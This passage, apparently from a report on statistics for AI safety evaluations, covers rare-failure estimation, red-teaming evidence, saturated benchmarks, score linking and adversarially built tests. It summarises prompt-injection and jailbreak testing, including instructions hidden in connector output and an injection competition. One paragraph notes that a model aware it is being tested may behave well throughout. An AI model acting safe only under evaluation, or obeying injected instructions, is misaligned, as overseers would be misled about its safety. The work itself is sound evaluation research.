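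Kaur then supposes that developers can run at most 100,000 trials. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on how far someone wants to cut the odds and how many trials they can run. It rises to about 9 in 100,000 if they want the odds cut to a hundredth, and falls to 1.4 in a million if they can run a million trials. OpenAI can analyse data on that scale, since Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations in their study of deployment simulation. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as failures can also raise a harm's measured rate above the boundary, though this changes what the rate means. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with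 biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

### Attacks that succeed against everything

The same reasoning works for red teaming, with one change. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe model. If $n$ independent runs find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

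$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

Kaur compares hypothetical procedures that all defeat unsafe models 90% of the time. One of them defeats safe models only 10% of the time. If a single run of that procedure finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of the prompts in a fixed test, the model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

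Another procedure defeats unsafe models 90% of the time and safe models 85% of the time. A run that finds nothing gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five such runs bring the ratio down to only 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one run of the more selective procedure. If the attack also defeated safe models 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1 however often the evaluators ran it.

The strength of the evidence from a successful attack also depends on the procedure. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $q_1/q_0$, which is 9 for the selective procedure, 1.06 for the one at 85%, and 1 for the one that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models. An attack success rate of 90% can therefore be strong evidence of danger or no evidence at all. A lenient grader can easily produce a high success rate that isn't evidence of danger, as in the translation attack described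 earlier.

To estimate $q_1$, evaluators can run the procedure on a model they know is unsafe. The FAR.AI leaderboard offers a rough version of this check. The search that failed against Claude Fable 5 succeeded many times against Grok 4.5, so it can find universal jailbreaks in a weak model. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because evaluators first have to establish that a model is acceptably safe.

### What a harder test buys

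Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes more trials than testing a single model. Suppose the old model fails at rate $p_1$ and the new one at rate $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

$$n \approx 6.18 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For a fall from 1% to 0.5% this gives 3,679, the same figure as Kaur's. A test of AdvBench's size would detect that improvement only 23% of the time. A fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 trials per model, but a fall from 10% to 5% takes only about 340.

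Harder requests make both models fail more often, so a developer needs far fewer requests to detect the same proportional improvement. This helps in the phishing example, where the gap between the two models' failure rates is about three times its standard error.

A result from hard prompts no longer estimates how often failures occur in real use, and it may not even show whether users will meet more failures or fewer. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while replaying randomly chosen conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The hard prompts cover only nine kinds of content, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they give little support for using hard tests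 as forecasts.

### Oversampling the risky conversations

Evaluators can study many failures and still estimate their real frequency if they oversample risky conversations and then correct for it. Take the new model and the new users from the earlier invented example, where edge cases make up 4% of requests. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 58 failures. Suppose the company instead sorts its traffic with an automatic filter and checks 10,000 edge cases and 10,000 ordinary conversations. It finds 600 failures among the edge cases and 5 among the rest. Simply dividing 605 by 20,000 would give 3%, ten times too high. Weighting each group by its real share gives

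$$0.04 \times 6\% + 0.96 \times 0.05\% = 0.288\%,$$

which is correct. The standard error is 0.023 percentage points, against 0.038 for the random sample. Random sampling would need about 52,000 conversations to do as well.

This is stratified sampling with reweighting, and how much it helps depends on where the failures are. With the old model and old users, ordinary requests caused half of all failures, so the same half-and-half split would be almost no better than a random sample. It takes too many trials away from ordinary requests.

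*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day without fixed groups. A safety model gives each post a risk score, and the system selects posts with a probability that rises with both their score and their views. A language model then labels which of these posts break the rules. Each post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In three policy areas, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. Precision improves by less than that suggests, because a violation with a low risk score gets a very large weight and can change the estimate a lot.

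Combining fixed groups with risk scores gives some protection against bad scores. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on several ordinary prediction models. On breast-cancer data, sampling by a poor score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. But on one set of handwritten digits, the score alone did better than the combination.

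The number of trials needed falls most when failures cluster tightly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of one in a million, takes about ten million random trials. They then gave language models many variations of school maths problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program finds which values produce the most errors, tries them more often and reweights the results. This reduced the number of trials by a factor of up to 156. But they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures, and a developer testing a very safe model would have the same shortage of failures.

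### When the rare event is in the answer

A model can refuse a request thousands of times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness in its word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

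Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and devote more of their sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their method also reads the model's internal state.

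*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from the model's replies alone, by splitting the event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long answer is one in a hundred. More steps can be added for even longer answers. The paper applies this method to runaway answers in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because its prompts come from an artificial distribution, the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to forecast real use.

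### Forecasting from the worst queries

All of these methods need to observe some failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that a test was too small to contain. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it would be bad, instead of recording whether the query produced a bad answer. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

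Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that if $p$ is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, $-\log(-\log p)$ should rise in a roughly straight line with $\log n$. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks $-\log p$ by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a bad answer one time in $10^6$, and the worst of 1,000 gets one in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will get a bad answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

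Researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. That margin is wide, but without a forecast, a test with no observed failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

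The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which fails when users or attackers adapt, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. In most of their experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that took little compute. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. Their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

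### When trials are not independent

Every formula in this section that counts trials assumes that each one brings new information. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in families of $m$ and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

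$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A result with no failures would then exclude failure rates above roughly 2% instead of 0.6%. These figures are approximate, and evaluators should estimate the correlation from the test itself. A model can respond very differently to rewordings of the same request. In one case, Angell and colleagues only paraphrased a request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

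The same problem arises when a test draws several responses to each prompt. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts and didn't report how many responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

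In red teaming, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires someone, preferably a different person, to start from scratch. Counting each message as a trial would make a failed attack look like far stronger evidence of safety than it is.

The most serious failure of independence happens when a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and treats all the tests alike. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing this and behaving well throughout. It would then produce a clean result at least 20% of the time, however many prompts the test used. A clean result could therefore cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a fifth of their value before the test, at best.

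## Replacing a worn-out test and linking old scores to new

When models pass almost every item on a test, evaluators can add more items of the same kind or write harder ones. They usually write harder ones, because rare failures take many items of the same kind to find. If models scored 99.5% last year and 80% this year, those scores would come from different tests, and evaluators would have to link them to tell whether models got safer.

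### Signs that a test has worn out

The most obvious sign that a test is worn out is a lack of headroom, meaning room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on the company's standard set of requests for forbidden content. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored a perfect 1.000 in six of the eight categories and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two, so no later model could score much higher.

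Differences between models also shrink until they are no larger than chance variation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on the same test a month later. GPT-5's reasoning version scored slightly lower than its predecessor, o3, on one measure of personal data and slightly higher on another, and OpenAI treated neither difference as real.

Grading errors also start to dominate the measured failure rate as real failures become rare. If a grader wrongly fails about 1% of answers and the true failure rate halves from 0.5% to 0.25%, the measured rate falls only from about 1.5% to 1.25%. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the answers marked as failures. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reports that the model scored 0.941 on images and text about self-harm. When researchers read the failures, they found that some were false alarms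 from the grader.

Such errors can mislead even when a test has plenty of headroom. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 score 0.808, 0.927, 0.943 and 0.868 on hateful content. Taken at face value, these scores mean the newest model failed more than twice as often as the one before it. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations.

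A test can also wear out well below a perfect score. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with a scoring guide for each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes it as approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the length-adjusted score fell slightly, from 57.7 to 57.0 out of 100, while the score on HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' use, rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI also found that gains on the professional version predicted gains on its other, held-out tests much better than gains on the original did. This predictive power is probably the best criterion for deciding when to retire a test, since it doesn't depend on how close the score is to 100.

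A saturated test can't show further improvement, but it can still reveal a relapse, so it is still worth running after evaluators retire it from the headline results. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all scored 1.000 on extremism, and then GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. The lower score could reflect a real deterioration or chance. The scores in this category are consistent with a set of as few as 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 would have failed four. In a set that small, the difference between four failures and none is within chance variation. An evaluator who had stopped testing the category after three perfect scores would not have seen the lower score or known to investigate it.

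### OpenAI's tests from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system cards are useful for studying how tests wear out because the company has published a long series of them and usually explains each change. When it released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported near-perfect scores on the standard set, with 0.99 for the older GPT-4o and 1 for o1. It therefore also ran a harder "challenging" set, on which GPT-4o scored 0.713 and o1 scored 0.92.

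In July 2025, OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks, the Challenging Prompts mentioned earlier, together with ChatGPT agent. It published them alongside the standard set and announced that it would soon stop publishing the older one. Publishing both showed a difference between ChatGPT agent and o3 that the standard set did not. The two models did equally well on the standard set, but ChatGPT agent scored higher in all eleven categories of the new one, including threatening harassment, where it scored 0.803 against 0.672 for o3.

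OpenAI changed how it scored models on StrongReject, an academic test that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks, but kept the test's name. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) scored each model against the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each prompt, and GPT-4o got 0.37. Six months later, OpenAI reported the share of all answers that were safe, and GPT-4o got between 0.937 and 0.981, depending on the category. The higher scores don't show that GPT-4o improved, because the scoring had moved from something like a worst case to an average.

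By December 2025 this version was "highly saturated" too, and OpenAI removed the examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. Earlier results remain comparable because this filter leaves the number of failures unchanged. If half the examples are removed, every model's failure rate doubles and the ratio between any two models stays the same. But a new model could fail on one of the discarded examples without anyone noticing.

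OpenAI replaced the StrongReject test before it launched GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new test in which attackers probe the model and change tactics over several turns. The score is the defending model's worst-case success rate. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test and found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. On the filtered StrongReject, GPT-5.1 had scored 0.959 and GPT-5.2 0.975.

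OpenAI has separate tests for prompt injection, one of which hides instructions in the output of connectors, which link the model to services such as email. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 scores 0.649 on this test, GPT-5.2 scores 0.971, GPT-5.4 scores 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.963. In July 2026, OpenAI added stronger attacks aimed at web search and at function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, scored 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on the stronger attacks.

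OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, drops both tests because recent models had saturated them, and it gives no final scores for Astra on either. This leaves a gap in the record, especially for the search and function-call test, where published scores had reached only 0.946. OpenAI now relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. The average defence rate against hidden instructions rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Astra reached 99.99% on a related test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions. OpenAI introduced that test only in July and now considers it saturated too.

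A problem can persist after models saturate the test for it. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trying 15 times could raise GPT-Red's failure rate of 0.21% to about 3% at most, so repetition alone doesn't explain the 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must also have been harder for the model, or its scenarios more demanding.

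The metric also changed with the Astra card. OpenAI previously used "not_unsafe", which counted outputs that its policies allow. It now reports a safe completion rate, which requires both the model's response and its actions to be acceptable. The two metrics should nearly always agree on plain conversations, but the new one is stricter for a model that can send emails or delete files, because an acceptable response no longer makes up for a harmful action.

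OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change over time. The GPT-5.6 card has almost the same warning, so readers should compare models only within one card's table.

### Whether a model keeps its score

OpenAI's warning is easy to check, because the same models appear in several cards. On the connector test, the reasoning versions of four models received these scores:

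| Connector test | December 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.963 | 1.000 |

The test had a different name in December, but its description matches. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 18.9% to 35.1% in four months, long after its release. In April, GPT-5.5 seemed to fail about 18 times as often as GPT-5.4. By July, GPT-5.5 had no failures.

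On the Production Benchmarks, these shifts changed the conclusions about GPT-5.4. Its own scores were the same in March and April, but GPT-5.2's scores moved in seven of the nine categories. Three of them matter most:

| Production Benchmarks | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.2, April card | GPT-5.4, both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 |
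| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 |

In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by a statistically significant 7.7 percentage points on nonviolent illicit behaviour. With April's figure for GPT-5.2, the improvement is 0.7 points. In the other two categories, GPT-5.4 looked worse than GPT-5.2 in March and better in April.

OpenAI gives two general reasons why an older model's reported score may change. It compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, which it may have updated since launch, and the evaluations vary. A reader can sometimes tell which reason applies by using one model as a control for another. Between the o1 card in December and the GPT-4.5 card in February, GPT-4o's score on the challenging set rose from 0.713 to 0.83 while o1's stayed at 0.92, which suggests that GPT-4o changed and the test did not. The score for answering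 harmless requests fell for both models, from 0.91 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.93 to 0.79 for o1, so that test or its grader probably changed. The distinction affects how much GPT-4.5 seems to have improved on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 0.85 on the challenging set, so its failure rate was almost half that of December's GPT-4o but only slightly lower than that of February's.

The July 2026 table is harder to trust. GPT-5.5's score on simulated conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 in April to 0.820, but GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 had the same scores as before, to three decimals, on this test and all the Production Benchmarks. Models that answer with some randomness rarely repeat every score exactly, so OpenAI probably reused the older figures and reran only GPT-5.5. If so, a single table can mix results from different versions of a test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.991, so its failure rate was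 one-twentieth of GPT-5.5's in July but about half of GPT-5.5's in April.

Separate harassment scores disappeared from the record in the same way. In April, harassment was one of the most informative categories, with the four models scoring 0.706, 0.810, 0.790 and 0.822 and ample room left to improve. In July, OpenAI merged it with hate to remove overlaps, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the combined category. The three older models' scores in that row are identical to their April scores for hate alone. We therefore can't tell from the row whether GPT-5.5 got better at handling harassment, and no later card can continue the harassment series.

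HealthBench shows a better way to handle a change in scoring. When OpenAI began correcting for answer length and updated its implementation in April, it recomputed the results for earlier models and published them beside the new ones. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 grew from less than one point to five points before the length correction and 2.8 points after it. The recomputed results form a continuous series with the new ones and replace the old figures, which are no longer usable.

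### Rerunning old models and keeping secret anchors

The simplest way to link two tests is to run the same model on both. If a company runs its previous model on the new items, with the same settings and grader as its new model, it can compare the two models directly and ignore the old test. OpenAI did this with o3 in July 2025. The previous model must be the exact version the company ran on the old test, not an updated model with the same name.

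This method stops working when a company switches the old model off, because evaluators can no longer get new answers from it. Before that happens, the company should run the old model on the new test and save all the answers, so that evaluators can regrade them years later if the policy or the grader changes. A set of items that the old model failed is also biased against that model.

Evaluators can link old scores to new ones without the old model by using secret anchor items. They put the same items, say 200 of them, into every version of the test and never publish them or train on them. A model from 2026 and one from 2028 can then be compared on those items, even if the rest of the test has changed completely. With 200 items and a score near 80%, the standard error is almost three percentage points, which is small enough to detect large changes but not small ones.

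Anchors need to be hard enough that models still fail some of them, and they should cover the same kinds of request as the full test. They are also difficult to keep secret, because an outside evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send them to the company that runs it and trust the company not to use them. If scores suddenly improve on the anchors but don't improve similarly on fresh items, that is a sign the anchors have leaked.

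### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who had taken different versions of an exam. Applied to safety tests, its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each model $i$ a safety level $\theta_i$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability $p_{ij}$ that the model fails the item then follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j-\theta_i .$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of failure. A failure rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one failure for every four passes. If one model's safety level is one unit higher than another's, its odds of failure are lower by a factor of about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. This makes it possible to compare models that took different items, as long as shared items or models link the tests.

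Evaluators have to link the two tests because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every difficulty and every safety level would leave all the predicted failure rates unchanged. Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.4 in the analysis of last year's test and −0.3 in a separate analysis of this year's. Adding 0.7 to all of this year's difficulties and safety levels puts the two tests on one scale. Exam boards call this step equating. If most anchors have moved by about 0.7 but one has moved by 3, that item has probably leaked, or the grader now scores it differently, and evaluators should leave it out of the link.

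A more flexible version multiplies the right-hand side by a number $a_j$, the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates safe models from unsafe ones. Discrimination also helps find bad labels. If safer models fail an item at least as often as less safe ones, somebody should read it. A permitted translation request that the grader marks as a violation could easily show this pattern, since a more capable model might translate more faithfully.

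Item response theory needs a lot of data. A company with six models of its own can fit the Rasch model, especially if it draws several answers per item, but it can't reliably estimate each item's discrimination. The theory also assumes that a single number can describe how safe a model is. That assumption fails when a model gets better at child safety and worse at resisting persuasion, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in the Italian institute's tests. Each area then needs its own scale.

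### Chaining two tests together

Where neither the oldest nor the newest model has taken both tests, a model in between can connect them. Take three invented models with these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.990 | – |
| Model B | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Model C | – | 0.88 |

On the old test, the odds of failure roughly halve from A to B. On the new test, they fall by a factor of 0.55 from B to C:

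$$\frac{0.005/0.995}{0.010/0.990}\approx 0.50, \qquad \frac{0.12/0.88}{0.20/0.80}\approx 0.55 .$$

Multiplying the two gives a combined factor of about 0.27, so C's odds of failure are a little over a quarter of A's. The calculation uses odds because multiplying failure rates can produce a rate above 100%. For example, if B failed on 60% of a very hard test and A failed twice as often, A's failure rate would be 120%.

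The result looks more precise than it is. If each test had 1,000 prompts, the first factor would depend on 10 failures by A and 5 by B. If all the results are independent, the 95% interval for the combined factor runs from about 0.09 to 0.82, and about 95% of the variance comes from the old test. Chaining tests can't recover information missing from a saturated test, and each further test adds its own error. Evaluators should therefore introduce a new test while the old one still produces a reasonable number of failures.

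Chaining also assumes that B was the same model both times, with the same settings and the same standard for what counts as unsafe. Most importantly, it assumes that the improvement from A to B on the old items would carry over to the new ones. If it does, A should score about 0.67 on the new test, which evaluators can check if A still runs. If A scored 0.78 instead, the improvement from A to C on the new items would be a factor of 0.48, and most of the gain on the old test would have been specific to that test.

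OpenAI's prompt-injection tests fail this check badly. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the odds of failure fell to 0.004 times their previous value on the connector test and to 0.32 times on the search and function-call test. Both sets of scores come from the GPT-5.6 card and compare the same two models, yet the changes in odds differ more than eightyfold. OpenAI disclosed in March that the connector items came from the same data as its training material, which may explain part of the gap, since the test couldn't show how well a model handles new attacks. On an earlier function-call test from that source, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 scored 1.000, 0.996 and 0.978, against 0.423, 0.568 and 0.697 on the harder one. Because the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, no statistical method could link them into one meaningful scale.

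Averaging over items of different difficulty causes a subtler problem. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of item, which the old model fails 10% and 90% of the time. If a new model halves the odds of failure on both, the failure rates become 5.3% and 81.8%. The average falls from 50% to 43.5%, so the odds calculated from it are multiplied by 0.77 instead of 0.5. Odds calculated from overall scores can therefore understate an improvement that is the same on every item, by an amount that depends on the mix of difficulties. Item response theory avoids this by working with individual items.

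### Keeping the test fixed

Evaluators can avoid all this by never changing the test. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of models that accept images as well as text. A team of 26 red teamers had written the prompts for the first phase, which *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes. Half the prompts contain an image, and each of these has a text-only partner that uses the same attack strategy. People rated every answer on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" without knowing which model had written it. There were 82,256 ratings in all. The attack success rates in the appendix are:

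| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19% (GPT-4o) | 27% (GPT-5) |
| Claude | 9% (Sonnet 3.5) | 19% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Pixtral | 62% (12B) | 55% (Large) |
| Qwen | 39% (VL Plus) | 34% (Omni) |

Since the prompts stayed the same, harder items can't explain the increases for GPT and Claude. But the raters changed, with seventeen in the first phase and twelve in the second. If the second group was stricter, all the later models would look worse than they are. Strictness alone can't explain the results, because it would have raised all four rates and two of them fell. It could still have exaggerated the rise for GPT and Claude and hidden part of the fall for Pixtral and Qwen. The contrast between the families is therefore more reliable than the change measured for any one family.

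Ford and colleagues try to correct for this with a statistical model closely related to item response theory. It estimates how much harm each prompt tends to produce, how severe each rater is, and how the models differ. The standard errors for the later models are about four times those for the earlier ones, probably because comparing models across the two phases also means comparing two groups of raters. An easy remedy would have been for the second group to rate a few hundred answers from the first phase. Those answers would have served as anchors for the raters, just as secret items do for the test.

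The paper also gives two sets of figures for the first phase. In the main results, attacks on GPT-4o succeed 6.7% of the time with images and 4.3% with text alone. In the appendix, the rates are 9% and 30%. Text-only attacks on the GPT family therefore became about six times as successful in the next generation if the main results are right, but slightly less successful if the appendix is. Attack success rises overall for GPT and Claude with either set, but Qwen improves only with the appendix figures.

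Part of the rise may come from a change in how the models decline requests. The later GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often, and a flat refusal always gets the lowest harm rating. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where earlier models would have refused. Raters may have judged some of these answers mildly harmful, and Ford and colleagues' measure counts any harmful content as a success. We can't tell from a fixed set of prompts whether this change made the models less safe or more useful.

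A fixed test also becomes outdated. These 726 prompts cover illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, all in American English and with one message per conversation. They include none of the adaptive, many-turn attacks that OpenAI adopted when StrongReject wore out. In the second phase, success rates ranged from 19% to 55%, so the test could still detect changes in either direction. Once models pass nearly all of it, a third phase would show only that they still resist the attacks of 2025. Evaluators can keep a set like this as a permanent core for continuity, add new items every year to keep the test relevant, and report the two scores separately.

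## Reading tests built from earlier models' failures

Evaluators often add new items to a safety test by collecting what current models get wrong. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and Dynabench's hate-speech messages both started this way. Such tests stay hard for longer, but they are unfair to the models whose failures went into them, which can make a newer model look safer than it is.

### How the rounds work

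A dynamic benchmark usually grows in rounds. People or programs search for inputs on which a current model fails, and other people check that the model was wrong. Developers then train a new model, usually on those failures and older data, and the search starts again against the new model.

In *Build it Break it Fix it* (2019), Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook used this method to improve a detector of offensive language. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that the detector would classify as safe, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that got through. A year later, Yixin Nie and colleagues used three rounds of the method to build Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of this skill scored no higher than 50% on the last two rounds, where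 guessing gives 33%.

Dynabench then turned the method into a public website. An annotator types in an example, sees the model's answer at once and tries again if the model got it right. Across the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples caused errors that other people confirmed. Kiela and colleagues noted that people who are trying to fool a model write unnatural text, and that their examples may suit that model too closely. Question-answering models trained only on such examples had also got worse at ordinary questions. Kiela and colleagues proposed using several models of different designs as joint targets and mixing in naturally collected data.

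### Equal models, unequal scores

Suppose evaluators give 1,000 risky prompts to two models, A and B. Each model fails 100 of them, including 40 that both fail. The evaluators then publish the 100 prompts that A failed as a new, harder test. A fails 100% of this test and B fails 40%, although the two models are equally safe.

This is a selection effect. The new test includes all of A's known failures but leaves out the 60 prompts that only B fails. If B is A's successor, the company can truthfully report that failures on its hardest test fell by 60%, even though nothing has improved. The less the two models' failures overlap, the larger the effect. If they had shared only 10 failures, about as many as expected by chance, B would have failed 10% of the new test.

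Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took existing tests, removed the questions that were easy for one model, and ranked all 18 models on the rest. They repeated this with each model as the filter. No model rose in the ranking on the test it was used to filter, and almost all dropped several places, except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

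Filtering with strong models also changed the ranking of the other models considerably. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Because the scores were so close together, a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking.

The same penalty appears when people write the questions. On the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model that annotators had been trying to fool scored well below the 33% expected from guessing, mostly because of how the annotators chose the questions. But most other models scored only about as well as guessing, so the questions were hard for nearly all the models. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because they had few human-written tests to compare.

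### When a failure was partly luck

Chatbots answer with some randomness, so a prompt that made a model fail once may not do so again. Suppose model A always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and fails on each of the other 950 about 5% of the time. One run will produce about 100 failures, about half on prompts it always fails and half by chance. If the evaluators run the same model on those 100 prompts again, it will fail only about 53. This is regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time.

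Model A therefore needs to be rerun on the finished test, with the same settings as the new model. Otherwise, a new model that fails on 53% of the prompts could seem to have halved the failure rate without being any safer. Evaluators can also admit a prompt only after it has made Model A fail twice, in which case Model A would fail on about 95% of the admitted prompts in the next run. Neither precaution removes the selection effect, because the 50 reliable failures were still found by testing Model A.

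*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan. In it, 464 people tried about 272,000 prompt injections on 13 AI models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, sampling up to nine for each model in each scenario. Many failed the second time, even on the model they had originally worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

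### Astra and the static jailbreak prompts

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows why such results are useful and why they are hard to interpret. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, written by attack programs it had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra. The last column is calculated from Astra's score.

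| Kind of prompt | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible score on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
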